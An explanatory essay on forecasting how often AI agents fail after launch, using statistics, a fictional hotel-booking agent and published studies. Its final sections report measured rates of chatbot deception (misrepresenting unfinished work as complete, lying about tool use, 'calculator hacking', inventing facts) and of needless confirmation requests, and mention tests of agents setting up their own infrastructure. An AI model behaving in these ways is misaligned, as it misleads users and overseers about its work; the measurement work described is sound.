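Out of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked at a task-specific tool and another 40 looked but didn't try one. Of the 20 that ran a pilot, five succeeded. The failure rate among organisations with pilots was therefore 75%, compared with 20% for general chatbots. Fortune's looser wording has a basis in the report itself, which mentions a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions".

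The report also defines success in two ways. Under the chart, a tool counts as successfully implemented if users or executives said it caused a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. An agent that processed every invoice correctly could fail to meet the first definition because nobody had noticed a gain.

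The sample was also small. Challapally and colleagues interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. They say the figures for each stage rest on the interviews and are only "directionally accurate". If the figures describe those 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them. The NANDA project also develops technology for connecting agents, and the report recommends frameworks like NANDA's to companies disappointed with their current tools. Even so, most firms may well have seen little profit from custom AI tools by mid-2025.

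The same report describes another pair of figures that a developer might use inconsistently. In the text, tools built with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%, but the accompanying table labels nearly the same numbers as percentages "of deployments". If the table is right, two thirds of the successful tools came from partnerships, and the figures would not measure how often either kind succeeds. Challapally and colleagues add that firms that choose partners may already differ from the others.

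Another popular figure is that 80% of AI projects fail. RAND, the research organisation often credited with it, was citing other people's research, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* points out. For its own report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, RAND interviewed 65 experts about why projects go wrong. They blamed unprepared leaders, poor data, too little investment in infrastructure and technology that wasn't ready. Because the experts were chosen to explain failures, their interviews can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

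The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. This is a forecast with a deadline still a year away, so it can't serve as a record of past cases.

Even a perfect survey of AI projects would only show how many succeeded, while a developer needs to know how often an agent will make mistakes. A firm might cancel an invoice agent that gets 98% of payments right because its accounting software now includes the same feature for free. If nobody checks the payments, another firm might spend years using an agent that gets 15% of them wrong. Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail* describes researchers who spent four years observing AI projects at a fashion company and traced the problems to how developers and other staff dealt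 with one another early on. Such problems can easily make a project fail, but knowing about them is little help in predicting how many invoices an agent will misread.

Project surveys suggest that many agents never get past a pilot, so the agents with a record of real use are mostly those that performed well enough to be launched. A developer who compares a prototype with launched agents is therefore choosing too favourable a comparison class.

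### Old agents and new ones

The most serious objection to all four classes is that AI improves so quickly that past failures no longer apply. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone who had used the 2025 agents as a reference class for this model would have badly underestimated it, forecasting almost certain failure on any given project.

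Using only recent agents wouldn't have been enough either. In Anthropic's results, two other very recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded about 21% of the time, about half as often as the best model.

Professional forecasters have made the same mistake. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on several AI benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reported that the forecasters expected the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems to reach about 13% by June 2022, and it reached 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute later ran a tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

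Developers can overestimate their own agents even if forecasters underestimate next year's models. The forecasters were outsiders predicting the best score that any model would reach on a test, while a developer predicts how one agent will do with real customers. Steinhardt's results hint at such a difference, because progress fell short of the forecast on only one of his benchmarks, which measured whether image classifiers could withstand deliberate tampering.

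Still, the objection limits how useful old cases are. A failure rate from a three-year-old agent is probably too high for a new one doing the same work. If the developer's forecast is too optimistic by a few percentage points and the reference class's failure rate is too high by 20, using the reference class to correct the forecast will make it worse.

### Comparing the gap instead of the failure rate

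A forecast can instead use the gap between test and deployment failure rates in past cases, which may change more slowly than the failure rate. Suppose the previous invoice agent failed on 4% of test invoices and 7% of real ones, a gap of three percentage points. The new version, which uses a better model, fails on 1% of test invoices. Using the old deployment failure rate gives a forecast of 7%, which ignores the model's improvement. Adding the old gap to the new version's test failure rate gives 4%.

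The gap could plausibly last even as models improve. A better model reads blurred scans more accurately in the test and in real use, so both failure rates fall. But the team can still launch whichever version scored highest, or write test invoices that all have order numbers when a tenth of the real ones don't. These team habits may change slowly.

The gap may also change. It could widen if models recognise tests more often, or if a manager sees the better scores and starts giving the agent disputed invoices that staff used to handle. A better agent might also narrow the gap by noticing that an order number is missing and asking for it.

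It isn't clear whether the new version will keep the old difference between real and test failure rates or the old ratio. The old difference of three percentage points would mean failures on 4% of real invoices, while the old ratio of 1.75 would mean failures on 1.75%. The difference may be about right if the extra failures come from a kind of invoice that the test left out and the new model can't handle either. The ratio makes more sense if real invoices are harder versions of the test ones.

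The available evidence doesn't settle which past cases a new agent should be compared with. On Princeton's tracker, the accuracy of 15 agents ranges from 17% to 80%, while their overall reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. So some weaknesses persist as models get better at their tasks. But the reliability scores combine several measures, each with its own scale, and they all come from tests, so they don't directly measure the difference between tests and use.

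Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the gap between test results and later performance varies a lot. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in independent hospitals than Epic had reported, but its second did about as well as reported. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents with nearly equal development scores performed very differently from one another on new cases. The idea that the gap stays stable across a team's launches is still a hypothesis. Testing it would require failure rates from before and after each of a series of launches by the same team, which companies rarely publish. A firm can start its own series by keeping the test results for each version and auditing a sample of real invoices after launch.

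### Can an "outside view" justify anything?

With so many reference classes to choose from, a developer can usually find one that supports the forecast they already wanted. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader version of this complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), a blog post about debates over the future of AI. He had noticed people using the term "outside view" to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. By his rough guess, only a fifth of the uses involved a reference class.

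Kokotajlo worried that people were justifying these habits with research on a different method. The experiments that favour the outside view tested forecasts based on the statistics of similar cases. They don't show that it is wise to mark down a forecast by whatever amount feels right. A manager who says "on the outside view, let's double the failure rate" has picked the number by intuition, even if the new forecast is better. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead.

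The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a new name wouldn't help much, because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting" and pick the class that gave the answer they wanted. He proposed that if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't claim the authority of statistics. He thought the successful experiments involved cases that clearly belonged together, such as how late someone finishes their Christmas shopping each year.

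Yudkowsky's test is useful for the invoice agent. If the firm's six other agents all answer questions from staff or customers, and none moves money, the invoice agent is the odd one out and their failure rates are only an analogy. The test can't be used when the only comparison is the previous version, because a class of one has no differences among its members. Another commenter objected that the line isn't so sharp. Even the shopper has to assume that this year will be like the last ten, which is also a judgement, though a much safer one.

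Others wanted to keep the term "outside view". One later reviewer of the post called the ban too absolute and said that remembering to take an outside view had often improved their forecasts. Another found the term useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from those based on mechanisms, without implying that either kind was better. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder version of his advice would be sensible, but he stood by the original.

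The two sides disagree mostly about vocabulary. Both would want a developer who appeals to past cases to say which cases they are and why they are the right ones. The choice can still be biased. The planners of Edinburgh's tram openly named their class of past cases, but chose one that suited them. Cheating would be harder if the team had to write down its class and its reasons before anyone looked up the failure rates. A manager who wants to launch the invoice agent will prefer the vendors' 1% to 2% over the accountants' 7%, but would have struggled to explain in advance why three customers picked by a salesperson were a better guide than the firm's own invoices.

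## How is a failure rate calculated from tests and past launches?

Suppose a hotel chain's software team has built an agent that changes guests' bookings. A run succeeds if the right guest ends up with the right room, dates and price in the booking system. The team tries the finished agent on 300 tasks that nobody used to build it, and it fails 9 of them, or 3%. Before launch, the team needs to forecast what share of real requests the agent will fail, with a range around the forecast. (The hotel chain and all its figures are fictional.)

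### Luck in the test

Another 300 tasks of the same kind would probably not have produced exactly nine failures. A 95% confidence interval allows for this luck. The textbook formula is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of tasks. For the hotel agent it gives 1.1% to 4.9%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or an older formula, the Wilson interval:

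$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

This gives 1.6% to 5.6% for the hotel agent.

Both formulas assume the tasks are independent. Suppose the team instead wrote 30 basic requests and made ten variations of each. An agent that fails one variation will often fail others. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 tasks provide only as much information as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent tasks, and the Wilson interval widens to roughly 1% to 8%.

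Comparing two versions takes far more tasks than estimating the failure rate of one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, testers need about 356 trials of each system to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. The same calculation for failure rates of 3% and 4% gives about 5,300 tasks per version. If the hotel team makes a last change that raises the failure rate from 3% to 4%, its 300 tasks probably won't reveal the increase.

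### When nothing fails

If the agent had passed all 300 tasks, its failure rate could still be well above zero. An agent with failure rate p passes n independent tasks in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect result would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes n test tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. For 300 tasks the bound is about 1%, so a hotel agent that passed all 300 could still fail about 10,000 times in a million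 requests.

A single failure considerably increases the number of tests needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies how to certify software that learns by trial and error, calculates how many tests it takes to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%: 45 if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

The upper bound is not a forecast, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious figure as an estimate in a later calculation can distort the result. Suppose the hotel team lists ten kinds of disaster, sees none of them in 300 tests and gives each a 1% failure rate. These rates add up to 10%, although the same tests put the upper bound for all ten combined at 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects to combining several results from the rule of three for the same reason.

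### Adding the record of similar agents

The hotel team has launched eight other agents. It tested each on 400 tasks before launch, and staff later checked several thousand real runs of each. The last column compares the odds of failure in use with those in tests. The odds are the failure rate divided by the success rate.

| Agent's job | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use | Odds ratio |
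|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bookings | 1.5% | 5% | 3.5 |
| Refunds | 1.5% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Room service | 2% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Loyalty points | 2.5% | 9% | 3.9 |
| Supplier invoices | 4% | 10% | 2.7 |
| Complaints | 5% | 18% | 4.2 |
| Staff rotas | 6% | 7% | 1.2 |
| Event enquiries | 8% | 15% | 2.0 |

On average, these agents failed on 10% of real requests. One way to use that record is to treat it as a small amount of extra test data. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate with two numbers, which act like a count of earlier failures and a count of earlier successes. Beta(4, 36) has a mean of 4/40, or 10%, and a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, close to the spread among the eight agents. It is the team's prior, meaning its belief before it sees the new test. The team then adds the 9 failures and 291 successes:

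$$\text{estimate} = \frac{4+9}{40+300} = \frac{13}{340} \approx 3.8\%.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the new result towards the class average. The pull is weak here because the test counts as 300 tasks and the record as 40, so the test gets 88% of the weight.

An estimate of 3.8% would still be very optimistic. The eight earlier agents also had an average failure rate of 3.8% in tests, but only one did that well or nearly that well in use. The new agent's test result is fairly ordinary for this team, and agents with similar results have usually failed around 10% of the time in use.

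The calculation misses this because it treats the 300 test tasks as a fair sample of real requests. Under that assumption, the test result can be wrong only by chance, and the chance error is small with 300 tasks. The correction also shrinks toward zero as the test grows. If the agent had failed 90 of 3,000 tasks, the estimate would be 94/3,040, or 3.1%, close to the test's own 3%, even though the larger test would be no more like real use.

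Shrinkage helps correct for lucky test results, as when a team launches the best of twenty versions, but it can't correct for guests who behave differently from the people who wrote the test.

### Correcting for the gap between tests and use

The team can use the last column of the table to correct for that difference. All eight agents did worse in use than in tests. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse, the chance of all eight doing worse would have been 1 in 256.

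The team averages the ratios geometrically, which means taking their logarithms, averaging those and converting back. This treats an agent that did three times worse than its test and one that did three times better as cancelling out. The geometric average is 3.0, and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6. The new agent's odds of failure in the test were 9/291, or 0.031, so the forecast is

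$$3 \times \frac{9}{291} = 0.093, \qquad \frac{0.093}{1+0.093} \approx 8.5\%.$$

Multiplying the odds of failure is safer than multiplying the failure rate. Tripling a 40% failure rate would give an impossible 120%, but tripling the odds gives a failure rate of 67%. For small failure rates, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

The range comes from how much the ratio has varied between launches. For an 80% prediction interval, the calculation on the logarithmic scale is

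$$\pm\, 1.415 \times 0.6 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{8}} \approx \pm\, 0.90.$$

The 0.6 is the spread among past launches. The 1/8 under the square root allows for uncertainty about the average ratio, which is estimated from eight launches. The 1.415 comes from Student's t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. It would be 1.28 with many launches, but it is larger here because eight launches give only a rough idea of the spread. Since $e^{0.90}$ is 2.46, the odds run from 0.093/2.46 = 0.038 to 0.093 × 2.46 = 0.228. These correspond to failure rates of 3.6% and 18.6%.

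The interval assumes that the logarithms of the ratios roughly follow a bell curve, which eight cases are too few to confirm. A simpler check is to apply each past ratio to the new test result. This gives forecasts from 3.5%, using the rota agent's ratio, to 22%, using the refund agent's.

The hotel chain can use the same calculation to decide whether to launch. If the chain will accept a failure rate of up to 5%, the agent has about a one in five chance of meeting that standard. From the test alone, the team would have thought the agent very likely to meet it.

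The 8.5% failure rate is the median forecast, so the agent is as likely to do worse as better. The average over many such launches would be about 10%, which is the more useful figure for planning staff across many agents.

### Counting the luck only once

The interval has no separate allowance for luck in the new test because the spread of 0.6 already includes the effect of lucky and unlucky tests. The true failure rate on tasks like those in the test could easily be 2% or 5%, but luck also affected the past test results, and each past ratio compares an agent's failure rate in use with one of those results. If the refund agent was lucky in its test, its ratio of 9.0 is partly the result of that luck. Adding the effect of luck again would wrongly widen the interval to 3.2%–20.5%.

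This works only if the new test is about as noisy as the old ones. The earlier tests had 400 tasks each, and the typical random error in their log odds was 0.31, compared with 0.34 for the new test. If the team had tried the new agent on only 50 tasks, it would have to add the extra uncertainty.

Luck in the earlier tests explains only about a quarter of the variance in the ratios. The rest comes from real differences in how well the tests represented actual use, which a larger test can't remove.

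Software engineers have used this kind of correction for decades. *Calibrating software reliability models* (Zhang, Jeske and Pham, 2002) proposed a calibration factor that converts the failure rate in a system test into the rate that users will see. A company can calculate the factor from test and field data for earlier releases, then apply it to the next release.

In ordinary software, the correction often lowers the estimated failure rate instead. According to *Adjusting Software Failure Rates that are Estimated from Test Data*, an estimate based only on tests is usually too pessimistic because testers put a program under more strain than most customers do. A team that fills its agent tests with awkward cases may also overestimate its failure rate. The factor of three applies to this fictional hotel chain, and another developer would have to calculate its own.

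Using both the class average and the odds ratio would correct twice for the gap between tests and real use, because the 10% average already comes from real use. If the team first shrank the test result to 3.8% and then tripled the odds, it would forecast 10.7%.

### Moving a forecast towards the average

Developers also form expectations from working with an agent, which no test score records. For the last of their five steps, moving such an estimate towards the class average, Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule:

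$$\text{forecast} = \text{class average} + \rho \times (\text{first estimate} - \text{class average}).$$

Here ρ is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes, from 0 if they were unrelated to 1 if they matched perfectly. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

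Suppose the hotel team's engineers think the new agent is their best yet and expect it to fail on 4% of real requests, the same rate as the room-service agent. If their earlier hunches had a correlation of 0.5 with the results, the forecast becomes 10% + 0.5 × (4% − 10%), or 7%.

Few teams will have a record of their hunches. For teams without one, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking how often the forecaster could correctly say which of two cases would turn out better. Someone who gets 80% of pairs right has an index of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, which can serve as a crude substitute for ρ. If estimates and outcomes both follow a bell curve, however, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of 0.81 rather than 0.6, and the editor's corrected forecast would be nearly 10,500 copies. People also tend to remember when their first impressions proved right, so they may overestimate how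 often they could order pairs correctly.

The rule assumes that the first estimate matches the strength of the impression, as when the engineers expect their best agent to have the best result. A raw test score doesn't fit this assumption. The hotel agent's 3% is only about a third of a standard deviation better than the team's average test result. The matching result in use is a third of a standard deviation better than 10%, which is 8.3%. Across the eight earlier launches, the correlation between failure rates in tests and in use is 0.53, so the forecast is

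$$10\% + 0.53 \times (8.3\% - 10\%) \approx 9.1\%.$$

Putting 3% straight into the formula would have given 6.3%, because it confuses a failure rate in tests with one in use.

The result of 9.1% is close to the 8.5% from the odds ratio, but only because the new agent's test result was nearly average. If the agent had failed 1% of its test tasks, tripling the odds would give a forecast of 2.9%, while the regression rule would give 6.9%. The rule is based on the expectation that an outstanding score is partly due to luck or an easy test. The hotel's record somewhat supports this, since the two agents that failed only 1.5% of their test tasks failed 5% and 12% of real requests.

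However, the regression rule would be too pessimistic if the new agent's test failure rate was 1% because it uses a much better model than the earlier agents did. Tripling the odds of failure preserves more of that improvement in the forecast. A team with an exceptional test result should calculate both forecasts and treat the difference between them as a sign of how uncertain the predicted failure rate is.

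Kahneman and Tversky also proposed calculating the range instead of asking an expert for one. In studies they reviewed, ranges that experts and others gave with 98% confidence typically missed the true value more than 25% of the time. Their formula multiplies the width of the range for the whole class by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Knowing the test result narrows the range by only 15% with the hotel's correlation of 0.53, and by 8% with a correlation of 0.4. Many of their students found this surprisingly little. They offered the procedures as suggestions and said that nobody had systematically evaluated them.

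### What moves the answer

The team can see which assumptions matter by changing them one at a time:

| Change | Forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 3.6% to 18.6% |
| Ten times as many test tasks, with the same 3% failing | 8.5% | about 4% to 17% |
| Thirty past launches | 8.5% | about 4% to 17% |
| Three past launches | 8.5% | 2.5% to 25.5% |
| Average odds ratio of 2 | 5.8% | 2.5% to 13.2% |
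| Spread of 1.0 in the log ratios | 8.5% | 2.0% to 29.4% |
| More group bookings than in the test | 15.3% | 6.8% to 30.8% |

Running 2,700 more test tasks would barely narrow the range. The team would learn more by finding out why the refund agent did so much worse after launch than in its test, and then making the new test more like real use. The range would shrink if later ratios were more alike.

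With only three past launches, the same average and spread produce a much wider range. Its upper end rises from 18.6% to 25.5%, mostly because three launches give so little information about how much launches vary. A firm with one past launch can't calculate a spread, so its range depends on judgement or on other firms' records.

The largest change in the forecast comes from the mix of tasks. Suppose that 15 of the 300 test tasks were group bookings and the agent failed three of them, or 20%. It failed 6 of the other 285, or 2.1%. If the hotel chain then starts advertising to wedding parties and group bookings make up 20% of real requests, the test result has to be reweighted:

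$$0.8 \times 2.1\% + 0.2 \times 20\% \approx 5.7\%.$$

Tripling the odds gives 15.3%. The true range is wider than the table shows, because the 20% comes from three failures in 15 tasks. The team also has to check whether earlier agents typically met more difficult requests after launch too. If they did, the factor of three already includes some of this shift, and the 15.3% is too high.

Engineers who test safety systems for nuclear power stations face the same problem. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated how much a perfect test result can weaken when the mix of real emergencies differs from the mix tested. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, but only six cover one rare type of emergency. If real emergencies follow the same mix as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate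 is 0.1%. If the rare type makes up about 10% of real emergencies, the bound rises to 4%.

If the testers can identify the rare type, they can bring the bound back down to 0.22% with only 300 more tests of that type.

### When some failures cost much more

The forecast also treats every failure as equal. Suppose that 90% of the hotel agent's failures cost £5 to put right, 9% cost £50, and 1% cost £2,000 because the agent cancels a wedding party's rooms. The average cost per failure is

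$$0.90 \times £5 + 0.09 \times £50 + 0.01 \times £2{,}000 = £29.$$

If the agent handles 100,000 requests a year and fails 8.5% of them, the failures cost about £247,000. Cancelled parties account for £170,000 of that.

The team can learn almost nothing about this part of the bill from the test. If 1% of failures are cancelled parties, there is a 91% chance that the nine failures in the test included no cancelled parties. If the share is actually 3%, with correspondingly fewer £50 failures, the average cost of a failure rises to £68. The yearly bill would then be about as high as if the failure rate had risen from 8.5% to 20% and the costs had stayed the same.

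Records of real use can help more than tests here, because the eight earlier agents have handled far more than 300 requests. The team could count how many of their failures cost over £1,000, although an agent for staff rotas has few chances to cause such an expensive failure. The team should also forecast expensive failures separately, because the overall failure rate can fall while costs rise, for example if an update fixes many wrong bed types but causes a few more cancelled parties.

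### Failures too rare to test for

To show with 95% confidence that the agent cancels a party's rooms in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the team would need about 30,000 runs without such a failure. That may be feasible, but stricter targets require many more runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs, even if none of them fails.

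Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

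Testing time is less of an obstacle for the hotel agent. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can run much faster in tests. A developer can also run thousands of copies of an agent at once. But a person or program has to check whether each result was right. If the checker misses one wrong cancellation in ten, or if the simulated guests never book for a wedding as real guests do, 30,000 runs with no detected failures don't support the claim.

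The problem remains even if engineers fix each failure they find. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a military command system that was repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so engineers soon have to search for faults that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If a nuclear protection system fails during testing, engineers have to correct the software and restart the whole series of tests.

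Littlewood and Strigini also show that if someone starts with no belief about a system's reliability and sees it work for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will work for another 1,000 is only 50%. By the same reasoning, if the hotel agent had passed all 300 tests, it would have about a 50% chance of handling the next 300 similar requests without a failure.

To conclude that a system is very reliable after a short test, engineers need strong confidence in it beforehand. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers can test a system for 1,000 hours and want to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. The test adds so little evidence that they must more or less believe this before they begin. A good record with earlier products rarely justifies such confidence. If a team initially considers every success rate equally likely,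 and all eight of its earlier launches avoided a disaster, the estimated chance that the next one will too is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%.

A dangerous act that takes several steps poses another problem, because an agent may get many more attempts in use than it had in the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of whether an agent could complete a task such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers often divide the task into stages, start the agent at each one and see whether it succeeds. Suppose there are four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each.

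How much that result proves depends on how much progress the agent keeps after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, the test shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If it keeps every stage it has completed, the same test supports that claim for only ten attempts. In both cases, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at any stage in use than in the test. The test can't check that assumption, and the hotel's eight launches show that a similar one can be very wrong.

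Developers can sometimes reduce the amount of testing by making most failures impossible. If engineers can prove that a program works correctly except in one region of inputs, its overall failure rate is the chance that an input falls in that region times the failure rate there. If one input in a thousand falls in the region, showing an overall rate of one in a billion takes about three million runs there without a failure, instead of three billion across all inputs. For the hotel agent, a fixed rule in the booking software could block any cancellation of more than two rooms until a staff member approves it. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof applies to a description of the system, which may not match the real one. For example, the rule would not protect a wedding party that had booked its forty rooms one at a time, because each cancellation would cover only one room.

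## How well do replayed traffic and staged launches predict failures?

The fictional hotel team had to correct its test result because real guests make different requests from the ones test writers invent. A developer with an earlier version already in use can reduce that difference by testing the new version on real users' past requests. The developer can also send the new version a few live requests before sending it all of them.

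OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave and compared the forecasts with what happened in real use. Developers rarely publish such checks of their own forecasts. But these forecasts cover misbehaviour in chat, such as inventing facts or writing abuse, not how often an agent fails at its task.

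### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation means replaying real past conversations with an unreleased model. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in place of the one the old model gave.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
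4. Fix a definition of each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same definitions to the new model's real conversations and compare.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and conversations with attached files.

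The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the replayed and the real replies, so a lie that it couldn't recognise would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

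### How blind the forecasts were

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results, which covered the second and third weeks after launch, until 21 April.

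After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. One was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 268.

### Simulation against the previous model's rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 forecasts for the three newer models. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the actual rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

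The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any sensible forecast will get the rough order right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates will continue.

That assumption is a simple outside view, with the previous model as a reference class of one. These are six of the 20 comparisons:

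| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have underestimated it by a factor of about three. But the simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's rate of such lies.

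To compare the two methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the real result, K cases in N replies:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Bigr].$$

The simulation scored better (lower) than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). The formula gives common behaviours the most weight, and the simulation's success with lies about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure with invented facts. Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have had nearly equal average scores.

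A test that replayed about 200,000 conversations did no better overall than copying the last model's figures. Williams and colleagues, who built this forecasting method, had registered a prediction that it would do better. This is only one case, but they overestimated how well their own method would work.

The simulation was more accurate than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasises the behaviours that changed because they matter most when deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable, but the comparison is biased against the old rates because it includes only cases in which assuming no change was clearly wrong, and nobody knows before launch which cases those will be.

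The simulation also did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult conversations that made earlier models misbehave. For harmful content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the usual tests in seven (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed the test, so it couldn't show a change. In forecasting GPT-5.4's actual rates, the simulation beat an estimate based on the usual tests for six of nine kinds of content. This advantage was barely significant after the corrections (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues don't treat it as confirmed because they had already seen the outcomes.

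### Which way the errors leaned

For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one matched the result. That split could easily be due to chance. But all nine forecasts that missed by a factor of more than 1.5 were too low, which made the model look safer than it was. Of the 18 earlier forecasts, which covered nine kinds of harmful content, 12 were also too low.

The forecasts came straight from counts of replayed conversations, so their errors aren't evidence that OpenAI's staff were optimistic. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to the simulation. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't for several behaviours. They suspect that the software generating the replayed replies differed from the software that serves real users. Using GPT-5.2's conversations in place of GPT-5.4's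 caused less error. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Chance explains little of this. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replays, and chance could plausibly raise that rate to 4 per 100,000 but not to 35. If the team had put a 95% range around each forecast that allowed only for chance in the replays, about half of the 20 actual rates would have fallen outside, so a developer who reported those ranges would greatly overstate the precision of the forecasts.

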